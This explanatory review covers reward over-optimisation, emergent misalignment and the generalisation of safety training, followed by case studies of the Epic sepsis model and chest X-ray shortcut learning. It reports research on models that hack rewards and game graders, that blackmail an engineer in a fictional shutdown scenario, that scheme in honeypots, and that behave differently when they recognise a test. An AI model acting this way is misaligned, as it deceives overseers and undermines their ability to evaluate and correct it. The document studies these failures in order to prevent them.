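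Sometimes developers can't provide that reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about those measurements. An honest agent gives its own best estimate, while another agent might give the answer that a human evaluator would judge true. The two can earn the same reward throughout training but differ when someone asks about sunshine, which nobody measured. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely an honest agent is, and it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

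### Can developers predict which goal an agent will learn?

In simple settings, developers can partly predict an agent's goal from its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve were trained on a single goal, and the rest were then trained on a second one. Brown and Young then placed each agent in 276 unfamiliar environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

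The agents did not behave erratically. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted on three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never encountered in training.

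These preferences depended on the whole training history. Agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour, and features from the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's other feature gained less than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young reproduced these effects with a small model of training, which they call latent policy gradients. In a simplified version, each colour and each shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed target, here 4, by adding equal amounts to the values of its colour and shape.

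| Training history | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A steady reward in the final stage of training does not distinguish the last two agents. They value a black cross equally, so in this model they earn the same reward when a black cross is the only object. But when both crosses are present, the agent that first trained on red crosses chooses the red one 73% of the time, while the other chooses the black one 88% of the time.

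The full model also estimates how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. It used 57 fitted parameters to describe the preferences of 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The experiments used one type of network, one kind of maze and one seed per training history, so it is unclear how well the method would work for language models.

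Earlier training may have similar effects in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a key with no use in the task still influenced an agent's behaviour in a grid world. This may be because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### When the reward is a flawed measure

In the experiments above, the reward was correct. Developers of language models often have to use an approximate reward, because asking people to judge every answer would take too long. They collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its score as the reward.

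In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far. To avoid the cost of human judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then trained language models to score highly on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell.

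They found that the true reward in reinforcement learning roughly follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, and α and β are fitted constants. The formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The made-up example below uses α = 1 and β = 0.4, which puts the peak at about 4.5. It also sets the measured reward equal to d, because in the experiments that reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

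| Distance d from the original model | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. In this example, training for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak would lose nearly all the improvement.

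Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall by themselves. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the true reward still rises, half as fast as the measured one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an error that raises every score by the same amount does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model keeps giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps.

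Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty on the KL divergence acted like early stopping, because it ended progress sooner without raising the true reward available at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

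Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much the number of comparisons matters. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the original model can't add much. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

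The predicted growth with M fitted the results well in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. But for the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not test the rule in full reinforcement learning.

### Recent reward curves from language models

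For most tasks, researchers can't calculate the true reward of every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where this is possible. A language model with 4 billion parameters explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features mattered. The true reward is high when the model names those features and no others. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps on this exact reward and on several flawed versions. Before training, the model's true reward was 0.731.

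| What the training reward checked | Final measured reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features were enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the right features were named, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Of the four runs, only the one with the lowest measured reward improved in true reward. In the second row, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. In the last row, the reward reached its maximum almost immediately and stayed steady, but the explanations did not improve. In 137 of the 150 steps, every answer in a group got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from.

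In repeat experiments, checking only whether the named features were enough led to a lower true reward than the exact reward did in all ten comparisons, clearly so in seven. The size of the loss varied too much to predict.

An agent can also get worse while its reward stays flat or rises. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward, which gave partial credit, held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward rose between steps 15 and 45 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

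A better grader helps, but it can only check what its instructions cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model to grade the answers against a list of criteria. With a weak grader, the reward was highest at or near the end of training. But the model's score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Early in medical training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met. That share later rose to 65%.

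With a strong grader, the reward stayed close to the panel's scores, but the criteria were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. Judges from the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The judges were language models, and each setup had only one training run.

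Developers can update the reward model during training to correct its mistakes, but new ones may appear quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates made a reward model agree again with an expert model's judgments. But when the reward model learned only from numerical scores, without the expert's written feedback, over-optimisation returned within 200 steps of every update.

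*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why developers can't detect the problem from the reward alone. If a grader accepts some wrong answers as well as correct ones, the training record shows only that it accepted them, so correctness could be rising or falling. In small simulations, independently checking a larger share of the accepted wrong answers made the trained policy less likely to produce them.

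## Does behaviour learned in safety training carry over to new situations?

Good behaviour learned in safety training often carries over to new situations, but good scores on the training prompts don't show how far. A model can behave well in conversation and badly when it acts on its own with software tools. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer can also make a model give malicious answers in unrelated conversations, without any sign of this in the fine-tuning metrics.

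Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a language model to be honest, refuse to help with serious harm and respect the limits set by its developers and users. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, and developers watch its loss on them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and developers watch the score from a reward model or grader. Training can over-optimise this score. Developers also test the resulting model separately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers stress the model to find failures.

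### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and tested how general it was. They generated secure and insecure answers to the coding requests. For each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent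 to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned in every subject, while those trained on correct answers stayed aligned, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning itself was the cause. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a developer who removes only absurd examples from the training data would leave in the more harmful ones.

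Earlier safety training made little difference to these results. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

They then tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. In all but one of the runs, the reward eventually reached its ceiling. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on, but a reward curve at its ceiling looks the same with either grader, because the reward depends only on answers to the training questions. The loss in supervised fine-tuning has the same limitation. The loss on insecure code measures how well the model predicts insecure code, not how it answers questions about ruling the world.

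Some flawed data sets have narrower effects. Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited the graders of real coding tasks, and it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When the data mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share that was incorrect.

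### Why a narrow change spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer of a model as a combination of a few features, chosen from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity, and people can often interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 based on how much their activity had risen after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then tested whether each one affected behaviour by steering, which changes the layer's activity h to

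h + αv

where v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it.

Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The researchers named the most effective one the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The researchers think the model had already learned to represent malicious characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened those representations. The written reasoning of some misaligned o3-mini models included references to taking on a "bad boy persona", which supports this explanation.

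Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Steering a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

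The spread is uneven, and developers can partly predict it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared each test prompt with the fine-tuning data inside the model before fine-tuning began. If a is the model's internal activity on the test prompt and c is its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts, their cosine similarity is

(a · c) / (|a| |c|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Prompts further from the fine-tuning data were less affected. This makes emergent misalignment look like ordinary generalisation, with similarity measured by the model's representations instead of by what the prompts seem to be about.

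A different training schedule may not avoid the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for solutions that fitted the data equally well without making the model broadly misaligned. They found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Some seeds of the fine-tuned BERT copies did much better than others, but for this task better solutions may not exist, or ordinary training may not reach them.

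Misalignment can look easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code caused in GPT-4o by fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such results can depend on superficial features of the data. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it is a reason to test a repaired model on more than the questions that exposed the original problem.

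### From conversation to action

In an agentic task, a model takes several steps and uses tools such as email or a code editor. Safety training that consists of conversations may not cover such tasks.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to hack rewards in production-style training. After standard safety training, the models did well on chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the reward hacking. Another remedy was inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable in that setting. The model may still learn the hack, but it is less likely to generalise from it to other bad behaviour.

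Anthropic had a related problem in its released Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test after learning that engineers planned to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether other parts of training had caused it, or whether safety training had failed to cover such situations. They concluded that the lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. They believe that in unfamiliar agentic situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. The misbehaviour was more frequent when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation. It also decreased during further reinforcement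 learning, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused it.

The researchers compared several kinds of extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the resulting models with honeypots, which are scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, in this case blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
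| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines to misbehave | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of the right action had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to the examples worked much better. The advice chats resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model had no action to take, yet they matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. The quality of these chats mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the rate of misaligned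 actions was 19%.

Two models that misbehave at rates near zero on these tests can still differ elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it can remove the evidence of a broad problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

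Safe behaviour may also be inherently harder to generalise than the task itself. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complicated relationship between a task and the safe way of doing it. For example, deleting a file takes the same command whether or not the file matters, but deleting it safely requires knowing what depends on it. An agent can therefore become competent at a new task without knowing how to do it safely.

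*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks they could finish without breaking a rule, but where breaking one earned more reward. The rewarded violations could become frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and they carried over to new tasks and scenarios. When training instead included feedback on safety, safe behaviour carried over too. It also adapted when the agents received wider permissions, which suggests that they had learned more than a fixed list of forbidden actions.

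### Evidence that good behaviour spreads

The best evidence for broad generalisation comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They then trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of compute, one on standard reinforcement-learning data alone and the other with 5% of that data replaced by these conversations.

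On held-out conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. More importantly, the model also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently by other people, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model was significantly worse on 3. It became less deceptive when using tools, although the added data had not trained good behaviour in tool use.

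These gains could have come from overlap between the added conversations and the evaluations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two more checks. When all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of reward hacking and deception. When the added conversations excluded health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations. Models trained on the beneficial traits also degraded less when the researchers later fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment.

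A good score on one alignment test is weak evidence about another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 ranked on different tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. This was more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but a developer could not safely use one in place of another. Scores for the beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, though some, including accepting correction, remained relatively weak.

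Kutasov and colleagues also found that training material can improve behaviour in tests it doesn't resemble. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats gave a small but significant further improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. Claude Opus 4.5, trained with these methods, had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the agentic tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations, and they don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking in training environments that encourage it.

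Such documents may work by changing what the model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had seen in training. The fine-tuning examples alone did not determine which values a model learned, so this is also a case of underspecification.

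OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, the second on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training. On questions similar to the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. On more realistic chat evaluations, those two did about equally well. On agentic evaluations, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

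These results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI used fictional scenarios in which an AI chose a good or bad action, while Anthropic's documents also explained the principles behind the AI's choices. OpenAI also did no safety training afterwards, to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic combined its documents with further safety training. Nobody has tested which difference matters. In OpenAI's experiment, a developer who tested the model only on questions similar to the documents would have overestimated their benefit.

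### When models can recognise a test

All of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently in use. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a research note for METR, had AI agents examine 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of cases in which o3 explicitly recognised alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its capability training, which included no alignment tasks.

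Recognition weakens the inference from test to use because it can act like a shortcut. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 90% of the test scenarios, the measured rate of violations is

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%

In use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate is 10%. Running more scenarios of the same kind makes the 1% estimate more precise but brings it no closer to 10%. The guarantees for held-out examples require test inputs and real inputs to come from the same source, so they don't apply here.

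A model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them. In a small experiment described as very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a honeypot task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model. But it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, so its low average on honeypots may overstate its honesty elsewhere.

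Test scores can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six responded properly less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. This may help reconcile the study with peralice's result, because the sentence added there also revealed what the benchmark measured.

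More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) placed honeypots among coding tasks in Google's alignment research code. Gemini models rarely recognised these as tests. They showed no scheming, meaning covert pursuit of their own goals, without encouragement from the prompt. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when prompts gave them a hidden goal or urged them to act more independently.

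Developers can also build tests from failures seen in use. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and turned the failures into evaluations. It found that better results on those evaluations led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use.

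## What has gone wrong in deployed systems that had passed their tests?

In the best-documented failures, the test scores were accurate, but the tests measured something different from what mattered in use. A hospital's sepsis alarm scored well partly because its inputs reflected what doctors already suspected. X-ray classifiers scored well partly by recognising which hospital an image came from, and a ChatGPT update that flattered people did well in user tests. Training longer on the same data with the same measure would not have fixed any of these problems. A model can also pass a sound test and fail later because conditions have changed since the test.

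### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it.

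In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results when any score of 6 or higher counts as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

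The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the choice of target. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh said Epic's definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one, though the company's analysis wasn't wrong.

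A model can appear to predict sepsis early under such a definition without helping anyone. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the order raises the model's score at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. If the test compares the score with the formal criteria, the score counts as a 45-minute warning, although the doctor acted first. This is called label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

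Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much a sepsis model's score depended on when they stopped counting its predictions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and changed only that cutoff.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
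| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such a sign came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review) that some of the model's input data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Some of the drop in performance may also be due to the model having less data earlier in a stay.

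Accuracy also varied from place to place. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an overall AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences between settings rather than chance.

Longer training could not have helped. The model was a penalised logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so once training converges, the fit to the labels is nearly the best possible. A better fit to the same labels would only have made the model better at predicting what doctors were about to do.

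### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. The new version adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own records.

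Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model during 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had first tuned it on local data. It did better than the old version at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The table shows the updated model's results with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

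| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore miss far more cases or get far more false alarms than it expected. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score, and the study excluded them. The study did not measure whether the alerts save lives.

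The new version depends less on doctors' actions than the old one. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the AUC for Sepsis-3 in nine hospitals in Massachusetts and the surrounding region fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions from before the first lactate test.

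They also scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. A developer and a hospital can therefore report different accuracy for the same model without either making a mistake.

The improvement can't be credited to any one change, because Epic replaced the definition, the type of model and the training data at the same time. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

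### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-known evidence on X-ray classifiers comes from research models, not from a product in clinical use. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image classifier on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested it on new images from the same two sources and on images from Indiana.

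The model's AUC was 0.931 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set and 0.815 on the Indiana images. It was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, both lower than on the combined set.

The reason is that 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from the NIH. In 73% of random pairs with one image of each kind, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. In another 25%, both come from the same place. Someone who always picks the Mount Sinai image, and guesses when both come from the same place, will be right about 86% of the time without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

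A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network identified which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray, with no errors in 6,254 images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so even a model built for a single hospital could use the same kind of shortcut.

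To test whether models exploit such differences, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
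| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the lowest score on familiar hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Still, the gap between the familiar-hospital and Indiana scores was statistically significant in every unbalanced set and absent in the balanced one.

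Models don't always do worse at new hospitals. Those trained on only one of the two sources did about as well in Indiana as on new images from their own source. The model trained on both had the best Indiana score of the three, so pooling the data may have helped even though it inflated the internal score.

Zech and colleagues stopped training once the validation loss had not improved for three epochs, so the models had converged by the usual standard. Training for longer would not have removed the shortcut. In the earlier example with a faint core feature, more training helped because that feature could eventually predict every label by itself. Here, the hospital adds information about who has pneumonia in the training data, so the model with the lowest loss uses it. Equalising the pneumonia rates removed the benefit of doing so. Testing on images from the same two hospitals could not have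 exposed the problem, and the researchers recommended tests at a variety of outside hospitals.

### Do newer medical models still do this?

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays also lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospital systems. The researchers had expected training images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on them also performed poorly on images from elsewhere.

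More recent evidence is mixed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two kinds of network on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The average AUC of the convolutional network, the same type that Zech and colleagues used, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because radiologists had labelled those images more carefully. (The two NIH figures differ because the sites share different sets of findings.)

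The alert thresholds transferred much less well. At the NIH, the convolutional network caught 42% of cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it caught 0.8% (one case out of 121), even though its AUC for edema was still above 0.82. This can happen when every score shifts by a similar amount. Suppose a typical sick patient scores 0.6, a healthy one scores 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. If all scores drop by 0.2 at a new hospital, the model no longer flags either patient, but the AUC doesn't show this because the sick patient still ranks higher.

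Heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the model are a common safeguard, meant to help doctors notice when its output depended on the wrong part. Chapagai and colleagues found that these maps were little help in spotting errors. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence scores reduced that to 42%. Keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

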